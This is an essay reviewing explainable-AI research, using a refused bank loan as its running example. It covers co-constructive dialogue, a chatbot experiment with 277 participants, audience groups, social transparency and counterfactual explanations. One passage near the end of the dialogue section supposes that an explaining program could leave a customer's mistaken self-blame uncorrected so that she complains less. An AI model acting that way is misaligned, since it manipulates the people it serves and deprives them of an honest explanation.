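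Adding true but irrelevant facts to an explanation can mislead people. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the details had been picked at random from the student's history. Participants who weren't told this had evidently assumed that nobody would mention a fact without a reason, which is one of the rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. An AI system that lists twenty factors behind a decision can likewise lead people to assume that all twenty matter.

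Miller also concludes that people find a statistical pattern unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with a cause. This is awkward for machine learning. When the user asks Miller's imaginary program how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it can answer only that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labeled "spider".

People do not always learn the most from the explanations they prefer. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a song recommender explanations that covered more or fewer of the factors behind each recommendation. Users understood the recommender best when the explanations were the most complete and accurate, but these explanations also took more effort. Most of the research that Miller surveys is about people explaining things to other people. He expects the findings to apply to machines, partly because people tend to attribute human traits to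 artificial agents, but that prediction needs to be tested separately.

Miller sees dialogue as the remedy for many of these difficulties, because an explainee who gets the wrong answer can ask again. The order of the exchange also matters. Antaki and Leudar give the example of the sentence "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This explains the heat to someone who has just felt the water, but to someone who doubts that the water is hot, it is an argument that it must be. An explainer therefore has to know whether the listener already accepts the claim, and be ready to defend it if she disputes it.

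Explaining by dialogue is older than the current interest in explainable AI (XAI). Around 1990 Alison Cawsey built EDGE, a program that explained complex principles in conversation. It asked users what they knew, guessed what else they probably knew, and left out or added material accordingly. But she tried it on only a few people, without a formal comparison. Miller suspects that researchers dropped this line of work when they turned to neural networks, because simplifying a network's workings became a large enough problem in itself.

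### One conversation, step by step

Much XAI research treats an explanation as an accurate description of a system's inner workings, the same for everyone. Some researchers adapt it to a profile of the recipient, including her job or expertise, which they fix in advance. In 2021 a group of researchers in Germany proposed a model in which both parties build the explanation, and the understanding of it, as they go along. They call this co-construction, and Buschmeier and colleagues take it as their starting point. Co-construction goes further than Miller's account, which describes explaining as a transfer of knowledge, and Hilton's, in which the explainer has found the cause before the conversation starts.

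Suppose a woman who earns 3,000 euros a month applies for a loan with monthly repayments of 1,000 euros. She already pays 400 a month for her car, so her repayments would total 1,400. The bank limits repayments to 40 per cent of a customer's income, which for her is 1,200 euros, so its system refuses the loan. She opens a chat window on the bank's website and asks an explaining program why.

A program that explains a loan refusal needs a partner model, a set of assumptions about what the applicant knows and wants. One applicant has never borrowed from the bank, so the program assumes that she doesn't know the bank's rules and tells her that her debts are too high for her income. She replies that she has never missed a payment. This is true, but it shows that she takes the refusal as a judgement on her reliability.

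Monitoring means looking for this kind of evidence and using it to revise the partner model. Face to face, an explainer can use frowns, nods and hesitations, but a program in a chat window has only the user's words unless it asks a question to check their understanding. Human explainers are not always good at monitoring either. Chi, Siler and Jeong found in 2004 that inexperienced tutors judged their students' understanding very inaccurately.

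The program then adapts its explanation to what it has learned, which is called scaffolding. Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the term in 1976 for the way a tutor helps a child with a task by handling the parts the child cannot yet manage. The program tells her that her payment record is excellent and is not the problem. It leaves out interest rates and the length of the loan, and shows her that 1,000 plus 400 is 1,400, which is over her limit of 1,200. Scaffolding is temporary, so the program should stop doing the sum for her once she can do it herself.

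She now asks whether she would get the loan if she paid off the car. At first she wanted to know why the bank had refused, but now she wants to know what would change the decision. She could hardly have asked this earlier, because she didn't know that the car counted. In the co-construction model, the two parties settle together what needs explaining, and this explanandum often shifts as they talk. The bank's rule stayed the same throughout, but the conversation changed which facts about it mattered to her. The example therefore fits the moderate version of the constructionist claim about understanding and doesn't require the strong one.

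The 2021 model describes the explainer's task using three quantities that can change with time t. U(t) is what the explainee actually understands, M(t) is the explainer's estimate of U(t), and G(t) is what the explainer wants her to understand. The explainer cannot observe U(t), so it has to act on the difference between G(t) and M(t). Monitoring fails when M is mistaken, and scaffolding fails when M is right but the next remark doesn't help. Suppose the woman types "I see" after the first answer because she is tired of the conversation. M then rises to meet G, and the program stops explaining, although U has not changed.

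The conversation also takes place within a wider social practice, and people know roughly how explaining goes. The linguist Miriam Morek found that the parties establish that a topic matters, settle what needs explaining, explain it, close the subject and move on. They also bring expectations about their roles. The program represents the bank, which has the money, and the woman may not like to argue with it. The formal part of the model leaves out this social level, although its designers say it strongly influences the rest.

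Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) saw signs of such expectations in a pilot study reported in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. They told 28 people that they would be learning about a topic from a chatbot. One participant put up with long answers as if their length were fixed, and never asked for shorter ones. Another blamed themselves for not learning the topic, and did not consider that the chatbot might have explained it badly. Ruth, the volunteer with the wrong printer lead, had reacted in much the same way. But people can also be bolder with a machine. Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher.

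### Four forms of understanding

To find out whether such a conversation has worked, researchers have to decide what counts as understanding. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish comprehension (knowing that) from enabledness (knowing how), and each can be shallow or deep. The loan applicant could end the conversation with any of these four forms of understanding.

| | Comprehension | Enabledness |
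|---|---|---|
| **Shallow** | She knows that her debts led to the refusal | She can apply again with repayments of 800 euros, because the program gave her that figure |
| **Deep** | She knows that the bank adds up all her repayments and compares them with her income, so the car, the loan and her pay all matter | She can work out that a rise to 3,500 euros a month would let the original loan through |

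Their main example is a computer program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a few lines until a counter reaches zero. A beginner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song. A beginner with deeper comprehension sees that each repetition lowers the counter toward zero, and may notice that the last verse will contain the phrase "1 bottles". Someone with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, while someone with deep enabledness can rewrite the program to correct the grammar.

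Comprehension and enabledness usually grow together, since trying things out improves a person's grasp of the principle and vice versa, but a person can have one without the other. Native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly without being able to state the rule. Someone may know about spinning wheels, fibres and twist but be unable to spin a usable thread. Buschmeier and colleagues think that an explanation rarely leaves a person with one kind of deep understanding and almost none of the other. The native speakers don't contradict this, because they didn't learn the tense from an explanation.

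Deep understanding of both kinds gives a person what Buschmeier and colleagues call agency, the ability to act flexibly and control her situation. They don't think everyone needs it. A customer who only wants to know whether to apply again next month may find a long account of the bank's rules annoying.

An explainee can claim to understand or can demonstrate her understanding, but only a demonstration gives much information about objective understanding. The philosopher Douglas Walton, whose work Miller discusses, therefore proposed that an explanation should end with a short examination, in which the explainee answers questions that go beyond what she has heard. Supervisors of dental students similarly check understanding by watching. A student may say that he understands a procedure, but the way he bends to look into the patient's mouth can show that he doesn't.

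The four forms are a way of sorting cases, and Buschmeier and colleagues offer no data showing that explainees fall into them. They also say that no fixed line separates shallow from deep understanding, because the standard depends on the subject and the explainee's goal. Researchers can therefore report deep understanding in two experiments while using different standards for it.

### A test with 277 people

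Fichtel and colleagues measured several of these forms in an experiment on whether a language model can explain co-constructively. They recruited participants online and asked each to learn about one of three topics by chatting for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The topics were the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes, and the human sleep cycle. They kept 277 of the 300 people who finished, excluding those who had not followed the instructions, for example by chatting about something else.

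All participants used the same model, but its instructions differed. For 138 of them, the prompt told it only to act as the explainer. For the other 139, a longer prompt told it to monitor and scaffold, defined both terms, and told it not to mention that it was doing so. Participants rated their own comprehension and motivation before and after the chat. To test objective comprehension, they then judged 14 statements true or false, such as whether a sleep cycle lasts about 60 minutes. Five multiple-choice questions tested enabledness, such as which stages of sleep suffer most when someone sleeps only five hours. Finally, participants rated how far their partner had taken account of their understanding.

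| Measure | Plain prompt | Co-constructive prompt | Statistically reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 12 min 26 s | 13 min 25 s | Yes |
| Messages from the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 | Yes |
| Sentences in each of the model's replies | 17.8 | 12.0 | Yes |
| Partner's co-constructive behaviour (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Own comprehension, before and after (1 to 5) | 2.4, then 3.7 | 2.5, then 3.8 | No |
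| Objective comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% | No |
| Enabledness | 67.0% | 69.5% | No |

With the longer prompt, the model asked more questions to check what participants knew, and participants volunteered more information. The effect on engagement varied by topic. People learning about sleep sent 9.4 messages instead of 6.9, while those learning about black holes sent slightly fewer than with the plain prompt and chatted for just as long.

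The longer, co-constructive prompt did not reliably change what people learned. Fichtel and colleagues write in their summary that co-constructive behaviours "can improve understanding of a topic", but their main comparison doesn't support this. Judging by the averages and spread of the scores, the difference in objective comprehension probably lies between 4 points in favour of the plain prompt and 3 in favour of the longer one, and 3 points is less than half a question out of 14. A modest gain in enabledness, of up to about 8 points, remains possible. Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. After chatting about Quarto, participants who used the co-constructive model rated their comprehension reliably higher (4.0 against 3.8), but their objective scores were almost identical (73.9 and 73.3 per cent).

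With the longer prompt, more participants scored at the top of the scale and more scored at the bottom. Fichtel and colleagues suggest from the high scores that the prompt helped some people and that the average hides this, but by the same reasoning the low scores would mean it harmed others. The overall spread of scores was nearly the same in both groups, and a small difference in shape could be chance.

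The reported correlations are weak. With the co-constructive prompt, participants scored slightly higher when the model explained more and when they did more explaining themselves. Other research has found that explaining something in one's own words helps people learn, but people who already understand a topic also find it easier to explain.

One reason for the similar scores may be that questions take up time. Multiplying the averages suggests that participants with the co-constructive model read about a fifth fewer words from it than the others did, yet they scored about the same. They could have learned more per word, or the test could have been insensitive. A person who guessed on every true-or-false statement would get half right on average, and Fichtel and colleagues didn't test objective understanding before the chat, so the scores don't show how much anybody learned.

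To examine scaffolding, they looked at how the model responded when a participant signalled that they had not understood, which happened in only 14 of the co-constructive chats. They measured readability with an index based on sentence length and the share of long words. The model's explanations became about 15 per cent simpler for sleep and 14 per cent simpler for black holes, but 38 per cent more complex for Quarto. As in the 2021 model, a bad adjustment could mean either that the model misjudged what the participant understood or that it judged correctly and explained badly, and the data don't show which. Software also labelled the questions and signals in every chat, and its agreement with human labels was modest, between 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

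The transcripts show failures of monitoring more plainly. Quarto has 16 pieces, each tall or short, dark or light, square or round, and solid or hollow, so there are eight of each kind. With the plain prompt, the model twice offered to talk about strategy. The participant, who had not yet understood what the pieces were, ignored both offers and eventually brought the conversation back to the rules by asking whether there were four square pieces, four round ones, four dark ones and so on. With the co-constructive prompt, another Quarto player wrote "excuse me" before dropping the model's question to ask one of their own. In both chats the explainee had to steer the conversation, which was supposed to be the explainer's job.

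### Dialogue against a fixed explanation

Both of Fichtel's groups had a conversation, so the experiment compares two kinds of conversation and does not show whether conversation works better than reading. Testing that would require a group that received the same content with no chance to reply.

Clark and Krych made a comparison of this kind in 2004, though between people and with instructions instead of explanations of AI. One person told another how to build a Lego model. Pairs in which the builder worked from recorded instructions, so that neither person could monitor the other, made eight times as many errors as pairs who could fully monitor each other. But Lego is a favourable case for this effect, because the speaker can see a wrong brick and correct it at once. A wrong idea about black holes is harder to spot, because it stays in the explainee's head until she expresses it or a question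 brings it out.

Questions may account for much of the benefit of dialogue. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI system phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them the reason. The participants had to do some of the reasoning themselves, and a well-written page that asks its reader questions might have the same effect. If so, part of the benefit of dialogue comes from people's own effort rather than from a partner who adapts.

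Results on adaptive partners are mixed. Fichtel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Robrecht and colleagues in which more adaptive dialogues made explanations more successful. Klowait and colleagues (2024) found some co-constructive patterns in the replies of a GPT-4-based system that explained AI, but only when participants actively drew the system into that kind of exchange. Llama 3.1 is well behind the models of 2026, which may be better at working out what a person has misunderstood. Even with a better model, if people still have to start these exchanges themselves, those who most need help will benefit least, because they often don't know what to ask.

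A text chat leaves out much of what people use when they explain things to each other. In the book *Social Explainable AI*, Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) define social explainable AI by three characteristics of interaction. Patternedness means that explaining follows recurring forms, such as the roles of the parties and the order in which they take up a topic. Incrementality means that the parties build the explanation piece by piece and adapt it as they go. Multimodality means that they use several channels, including speech, gesture, gaze and pictures. The chats in Fichtel's experiment had the patterns and some of the incrementality, but only one channel. Participants could object in writing, as one did by typing "this is a lot", but they couldn't interrupt a long reply with a puzzled look.

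One of the editors, Kary Främling, told Umeå University in *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems* that existing explanation methods mainly serve professionals, and that people whose loan applications are rejected cannot use the information. Buschmeier and colleagues make a similar point about tools that answer questions such as "What if my income were higher?" The customer has to know which questions to ask and how to interpret the answers, so she does all the work of reaching an understanding. A co-constructive program would share that work.

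In their final chapter, Rohlfing and colleagues consider whether a system's ability to adapt could be used to deceive and manipulate people. The bank's program learned from one remark that the woman had mistaken a rule about income for a judgement on her character. It could then correct her, or it could leave the mistake alone if a customer who blames herself is less likely to complain.

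## How the audience's group changes what counts as an explanation of AI

When a bank's AI system refuses a customer a loan, she may ask why. An engineer at the bank may ask why the system refuses more applicants than it did last month, and an auditor may ask whether it treats men and women alike. The answer that satisfies the customer would tell the other two almost nothing. XAI researchers disagree about whether a single definition of "explanation" can cover all these cases, and some have used SCOT to argue that it is too early to choose one.

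### Two research fields and two kinds of explanation

Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, treat explainability much as Pinch and Bijker treated the bicycle, with two research fields as the relevant social groups. In natural language processing, an explanation of a system's answer is often text that justifies it. In computer vision, it can be a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the system's label. The two fields may also evaluate explanations differently.

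Ehsan and Riedl argue that closure now would come too soon. Early XAI research mostly served developers and data scientists, and a definition fixed then would have left little room for later work on people without AI training. They add that AI research has made much progress without agreeing on what intelligence is. But they don't conclude that anything can count as an explanation. Researchers already share the goal of making a system's workings or decisions easy to understand, and Ehsan and Riedl want each paper to state what it means by explainability and how that meaning serves the goal.

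Ehsan and Riedl's example of vision and language researchers is weaker evidence than the bicycle of how groups shape a technology. A vision system takes in an image, so highlighting part of the image is an obvious way to explain the label it assigns. Language researchers who switched to images would probably start drawing saliency maps too, so the kind of data may account for much of the difference between the fields. Ehsan and Riedl also say that XAI has not had the 200 years that bicycles had to settle. But by Pinch and Bijker's measure the safety bicycle took nineteen years, and researchers were already building programs that explained their own output in the 1980s.

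"Explanation" has taken on more meanings in AI since 2022. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer community that works on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's outputs by tracing them to structures inside the model. This community works mostly separately from the older explainable AI (XAI) community. Dhar and colleagues propose choosing a method by first asking who needs the explanation, and they distinguish four audiences.

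| Audience | Examples | Knowledge of the subject | Technical knowledge | What they need an explanation for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | Low | High | Finding and fixing faults in the model |
| Operators | Doctors, bankers | High | Low | Using the output to make a decision |
| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | Medium | Medium | Checking fairness, robustness and compliance |
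| Subjects | Patients, customers | Low | Low | Understanding or contesting a decision about them |

This scheme sorts people by what they know and what they are trying to do, not by group. If a banker needs a simpler explanation than an engineer only because she knows less about software, a software course would remove the difference. Constructionists need a difference that remains between people with the same knowledge and task, because their groups have taught them to expect different things from an explanation.

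### What a single standard would settle

One argument for a single standard is that it lets people compare explanations. Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap! Bridging Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Human Understanding*, note that researchers have no universally agreed way to evaluate explanations. If two banks each use their own definition of an explanation, an auditor cannot say which bank explains its refusals better, and a bank could choose a definition that its system already meets.

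Lawmakers have set rules for explanations without waiting for researchers to agree on what counts as one. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and the official sample form lists reasons to tick, including "excessive obligations in relation to income". This is a kind of closure, and it makes refusals easy to check. The box about obligations would have been the right one for the woman at the bank, but the bank's program began with roughly that reason, and she misread it.

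The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for different explanations for a bank and its customer, but it does not prescribe their format. The Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as banks, to interpret the output, although this duty does not apply yet. The Act also includes a right for people adversely affected by a decision to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

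In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar duty in data protection law. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be an adequate explanation. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be.

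Technical guidance also leaves the format of explanations open. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed that an explanation should be understandable to its intended recipients. A 2025 specification from the standards bodies ISO and IEC describes methods for meeting the aims of different stakeholders.

Keenan and Sokol give a reason to expect several standards of explanation. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who treats law and science as separate systems of communication with their own criteria. Law classifies things as legal or illegal, and science classifies them as true or false, so an explanation can satisfy a court but not a scientist. Since anyone can look at an event in legal or scientific terms, a lawyer with a physics degree might accept an explanation at work that she would reject in a laboratory. On this view, the setting matters more than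 the person's profession.

Lawmakers have thus said whom an explanation must serve but not what form it must take, which avoids most of the danger that worries Ehsan and Riedl. A standard that required saliency maps would have aged badly. *Expanding Explainability*, by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, cites an evaluation in which the maps gave people very limited help in judging an image-recognition model.

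But an auditor still needs a way to tell whether an explanation is "clear and meaningful". A standard could require a test instead of a format. For example, people could receive an explanation and then predict which of ten altered loan applications the system would accept. Banks could explain the system's decisions in text, pictures or conversation, and an auditor could compare the scores. The scores would depend on who took the test, so the standard would have to specify the audience, and regulators would need to know which differences between audiences matter.

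### Three robots and two audiences

In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Ehsan and Riedl proposed testing the effect of the audience's group by giving the same explanation to two groups, such as the engineers of self-driving cars and the people who ride in them. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with robots.

Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing, but explained themselves differently. The first gave reasons in ordinary English. The second only announced its moves, as in "I will move right". The third displayed a row of unlabelled Q-values, the robot's learned estimates of how good each possible move was. Participants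 then ranked the robots on five qualities and had to justify each ranking in writing.

One group was 96 undergraduates on an AI course at a large American public university, who had already sat exams on the kind of learning the robots used. The other was 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups did not differ reliably in age or education.

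Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons. Across all participants, its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves. Ehsan and colleagues had generated its reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud, not to record how it had decided. All three robots chose moves by Q-value. The groups differed over the other two robots.

| Quality | AI students preferred | People without AI background preferred |
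|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Confidence that it could do its task | Neither | Announcements |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Neither | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | Neither |

So the students thought the robot with the numbers was more intelligent than the robot they found easier to understand. Many admitted that they could not interpret the numbers but believed they could use them to diagnose faults. One wrote of wanting, as an engineer, to fix things, and called numbers "concrete and objective". The numbers were Q-values, as only a few students guessed, and could show which move the robot rated highest but not why. The numbers impressed some people without an AI background for the opposite reason. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent",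 one wrote. This group also valued the announcements as confirmation that the robot was doing what it said.

The students' greater knowledge cannot fully explain their preference, because most of them did not know what the numbers meant. They seem to have come out of their course expecting numbers to be something an engineer can work with. This expectation resembles a technological frame, and it is the best evidence in these studies that a group can shape what people accept as an explanation. The evidence is indirect, because people who already like numbers may be more likely to take AI courses, and Ehsan and colleagues did not examine whether students had picked up the expectation from one another or from a textbook. The researchers also measured opinions of the robots, and did not test whether anyone could predict a robot's next move.

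Ehsan and colleagues mention a similar case from the workplace. Business analysts read an AI system's accuracy score as a measure of its overall performance, while data scientists looked for the kinds of error behind it, such as false alarms and missed cases. Knowledge is a simpler explanation for this difference than group membership, since an analyst who learned to tell these errors apart could presumably read the score as the data scientists did.

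### Vouching for a system instead of describing it

People who cannot judge how a system works may still want to know who is responsible for it. Most airline passengers know little about engines and have never met the pilot, but they trust the bodies that regulate both. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues asked whether similar assurances about who is responsible for AI, which they call social explanations, would make people trust it. "Social" describes the content of these explanations, since they are not built through conversation.

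Kroeger and colleagues first held four sessions in which 24 people discussed what they would like to know about AI systems. They then wrote explanations for online advertisements and showed them to 350 people in the United Kingdom. The technical explanations listed factors and their weights, such as 20 per cent for search history and 30 per cent for offline activity. The social ones contained a promise not to pass on the user's data, or a statement that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had certified the system. Others combined an assurance with a little technical information, such as that the user had searched for carpentry tools. After each advertisement, participants rated from 0 to 5 how confident they were in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions.

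Trust was low throughout, averaging 2.32. The type of explanation made no reliable difference overall, but its effect depended strongly on how participants rated their own digital skills. Technical explanations produced the most trust among participants who rated their skills excellent and the least among those who rated them satisfactory, the lowest of the three categories. Trust varied less across the categories when participants received assurances. Combined explanations did better than assurances alone.

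This is an effect of prior knowledge, or of how much people believe they know, not of any group they belong to. It also rests on few people at the lower end, because only about 62 participants rated their skills as satisfactory and only some of them saw technical explanations. The technical explanations were also longer, which may have put some readers off.

Trust is also a poor measure of an explanation. The sentence about certification would be the same for every advertisement, so it cannot explain why this one appeared. It addresses the different and reasonable question of whether anybody supervises the system, but it could lead people to trust a bad system as easily as a good one. Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a system that does not deserve it.

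### What colleagues know about a system

An employee who has to act on a system's advice may learn more from colleagues who have used it. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan et al., 2021) proposes building those colleagues' experience into the system, an approach it calls social transparency. In four workshops, 21 people from eight technology companies decided that a user should see which earlier users did what with the system's recommendation, when, and why.

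The researchers then interviewed 29 people from six companies. Eight worked in sales, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or health care. Each played a salesperson setting a price for a client. The AI recommended $100 and listed the factors behind its figure, such as cost and sales targets. Participants named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. They then saw three colleagues' past decisions, with comments. One colleague, a director called Jess, had sold below cost to keep a customer.

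After reading the comments, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. These figures don't show that people decided better. Ehsan and colleagues did not design the interviews as a test, there was no correct price or comparison group, and an example of a steep discount would probably pull prices down.

Participants' remarks about the comments are more informative. Some had learned facts that the model did not contain, such as the effect of the pandemic on customers. Others had learned what the company would tolerate, or in one participant's words, "what I can also get away with". A cybersecurity worker said that a decision was less frightening if even one colleague had done something similar with the AI, because the two would share the blame. Knowing about a colleague's decision would make it easier to overrule a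 system, but not to understand it. The same person warned that some employers would use the records for surveillance.

The comments help a salesperson decide whether to follow the model, but none explains why it chose $100. Ehsan and colleagues count this help as explanation because they define the term broadly, as an answer to a why-question. The answer depends on the group, because only people at the same company can treat Jess's discount as permission. A rival could learn as much from the comments as a new employee, but could not lower a price on Jess's authority. Occupation seems to have mattered less, since people in sales and in other jobs reacted in much the same way. Ehsan and colleagues suggest this may be because they chose a scenario that anyone could follow.

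A group's rules matter even more when the system enforces them. Kou and Gui (2020), in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, studied players of the online game *League of Legends*, whose AI moderation system punishes abusive behaviour with penalties ranging from a chat ban to permanent suspension. Punished players asked why on a forum run by the game's developer, Riot Games. Some wanted to know how the system had reached its decision, and others wanted to know what they could do next. Many discussions were also about the line between acceptable and toxic behaviour.

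An outsider could learn exactly which words triggered a penalty and still not see why other players found them offensive. A newcomer can learn why, so this is a kind of prior knowledge, though it is knowledge of rules that exist only because players maintain them. But players could agree about how the software works and still be wrong, because that doesn't depend on their agreement.

Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Sensible AI* for looking beyond the explanation itself. They turn the seven properties of sensemaking in Weick's theory into claims about AI. For instance, they predict that people who receive several explanations will take in those that support a positive view of themselves, and that people who have a plausible explanation will not look for an accurate one. They also predict that an explanation can hinder understanding if it arrives before someone has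 had time to think about the case. They illustrate these predictions with short stories but do not test them, and several concern individual psychology more than groups.

Kaur and colleagues' main example is a doctor who uses a program that predicts a diagnosis and shows which symptoms counted most. The display does not show that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the training data included few similar patients, or that nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family. Kaur and colleagues conclude that current methods will always fall short because they only try to improve the explanation. That conclusion is too strong for this example, because a better display could show the lack of similar patients, and perhaps the fluctuations, leaving only the nurses' observations to come from other people.

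The remedies Kaur and colleagues propose reflect this mixture. The program could show similar patients who received different diagnoses, which requires no change in how the staff work together. It could also ask each member of the care team to review the diagnosis alone before the team discusses it, and ask for reasons whenever someone overrules the prediction. Kaur and colleagues take these ideas from organisations that operate reliably in risky conditions, partly by paying close attention to failures. A hospital could test the separate reviews against its usual procedure by counting how many wrong predictions the team catches under each.

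### Group membership or prior knowledge

Studies within a single profession help separate the effect of professional group from that of prior knowledge. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that less experienced clinicians benefited most from AI explanations, while experts gained no significant benefit. The participants shared a profession, so the difference more likely comes from what they already knew, although seniority often accompanies experience and may have played a part.

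Much of the remaining variation seems to be between individuals. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six types of explanation in written scenarios, including one in which a bank refuses a 67-year-old retiree a home renovation loan. One type listed every cause, while others compared her with her own past, another applicant or a hypothetical version of herself. Miller's survey had identified contrast as a feature of good explanations, but contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall. People's ratings varied with who they were, what the decision was and how much mental effort the explanation took.

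People may differ more in their opinions of an AI system's explanations than in their understanding of the system. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a study of 149 people who used a system that flags inappropriate comments and explains its choices. Very few of their characteristics mattered, and only age and openness, a personality trait, affected how well they actually understood the system. Different preferences are therefore not enough to conclude that each audience needs its own explanation.

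Tailoring explanations to categories of people is also difficult. For *Mind the Prompt* (2026), researchers had a language model explain task plans to AI experts, experts in the relevant field, and non-experts. Evaluators read 72 explanations and tried to identify the audience for each. In a case about construction, they recognised 55 per cent of those for field experts, 44 per cent of those for AI experts and 37 per cent of those for non-experts, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that the audiences were hard to tell apart where the content remained highly technical. Because the evaluators were judging the texts, the result is little evidence of whether the intended readers would have understood them.

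Group effects are more likely to appear between cultures, because people grow up with different ideas about what explains behaviour. Psychologists have found that people in individualist countries, many of them Western, tend to explain actions by a person's beliefs and wishes, while people in collectivist countries give more weight to social rules and circumstances. If a chatbot explains its advice by what it "wanted" to achieve, that explanation might therefore seem natural in one country and irrelevant in another.

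Explainable AI (XAI) researchers have hardly tested whether an audience's group changes what counts as an explanation. The Conversation's *Understanding AI outputs* summarises a review of more than 200 user studies, most of which did not consider cultural differences. Among those that reported participants' cultural background, 81.3 per cent sampled only Western populations and 8.4 per cent only non-Western ones. Even so, 70.1 per cent of them extended their conclusions beyond the population they studied, for example to "people" in general.

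Research on other features of chatbots suggests that such conclusions are risky. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that a more humanlike design reliably made chatbots seem more human but affected trust differently across cultures, so a choice that builds trust in one population may undermine it in another. However, people can trust a chatbot's manner without understanding its reasons, and countries differ in education and experience with AI as well as in culture. To isolate the effect of culture on explanation, researchers could recruit people in two countries who do the same job and score equally on a test of AI knowledge, give them the same explanation in their own languages, and compare how well they predict what the system will do next.

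## Whether an explanation of AI can be understood apart from its social context

What an audience wants from an explanation is separate from what happened inside the system, and social context may affect one without affecting the other. If people in two countries preferred different explanations of the same decision, it would not follow that the system had reached the decision in two different ways. In a case simple enough to check by hand, the audience's preferences can be distinguished from how the system reached its decision.

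*Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a typical explanation of a refused loan: the applicant would have got it if he had earned 5,000 dollars more. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes what would have happened if the facts had been different.

Suppose the applicant earns 40,000 dollars a year, owes 15,000 and has spent four years in his present job. Real credit systems are much more complicated, but let this one calculate a score from three numbers, with money in thousands of dollars:

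score = income − debts + 5 × years in present job

It accepts applicants who score 50 or more. His score is 40 − 15 + 20 = 45, so it refuses him. With 5,000 dollars more income he would have scored 50.

### Five questions about one refusal

| Question | How to settle it in this case |
|---|---|
| What caused the refusal? | Trace the calculation, then ask where the formula and his figures came from |
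| Is the explanation faithful? | Enter an income of 45,000 and see whether the system accepts |
| Does it answer the question he asked? | Find out what he wanted to know |
| Does he understand it? | Ask him to predict the result for applications he has not seen |
| Does he accept it? | Ask him, or see whether he complains |

The cause of the refusal doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. The system would have calculated 45 even if the man had never asked why. If everyone at the bank believed his age had counted against him, they would be wrong, because age isn't in the formula.

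Faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output, also doesn't depend on the audience, but explanations can easily be unfaithful. Suppose the system counted debts double for anyone earning over 42,000. With an income of 45,000, the man would score 45 − 30 + 20 = 35, which is worse than before. Yet a program that estimated the effect of income from tiny changes around 40,000 would report that 5,000 more was enough. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that much XAI research works this way, fitting a simple model to one small region of a complicated one. They compare these simple models to Newton's physics, which works well for engineers but fails at very large and very small scales. A customer who doesn't know where the simple model fails may take it for a description of the whole system. A counterfactual avoids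 this problem if the program finds it by running the real system on altered applications.

Whether the explanation answers his question does depend on context. The system would also have accepted him with 5,000 less debt, or with one more year in his job, and all three statements are true. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a method for choosing among such alternatives, which looks for the altered application c that makes this sum as small as possible:

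λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here x is his real application, c is the altered one, f(c) is the score the system gives c, and T is the score he needs. The method raises λ, which increases the penalty for missing T, until c reaches it. The term d measures the distance between c and x, and minimizing it keeps the changes small.

When a program explains a refused loan by telling the applicant the smallest change that would have got it approved, someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change. Suppose an applicant would need 12.5 per cent more income, 33 per cent less debt or 25 per cent more time in his job. By percentage, the smallest change is in his income, so the program would tell him about that. A designer could instead compare each change with the typical difference between applicants. If that were 10,000 dollars of income, 20,000 dollars of debt and three years in a job, the smallest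 change would be in his debts, and the program would tell him about those. He would read a different explanation even though the system treats him identically in both cases.

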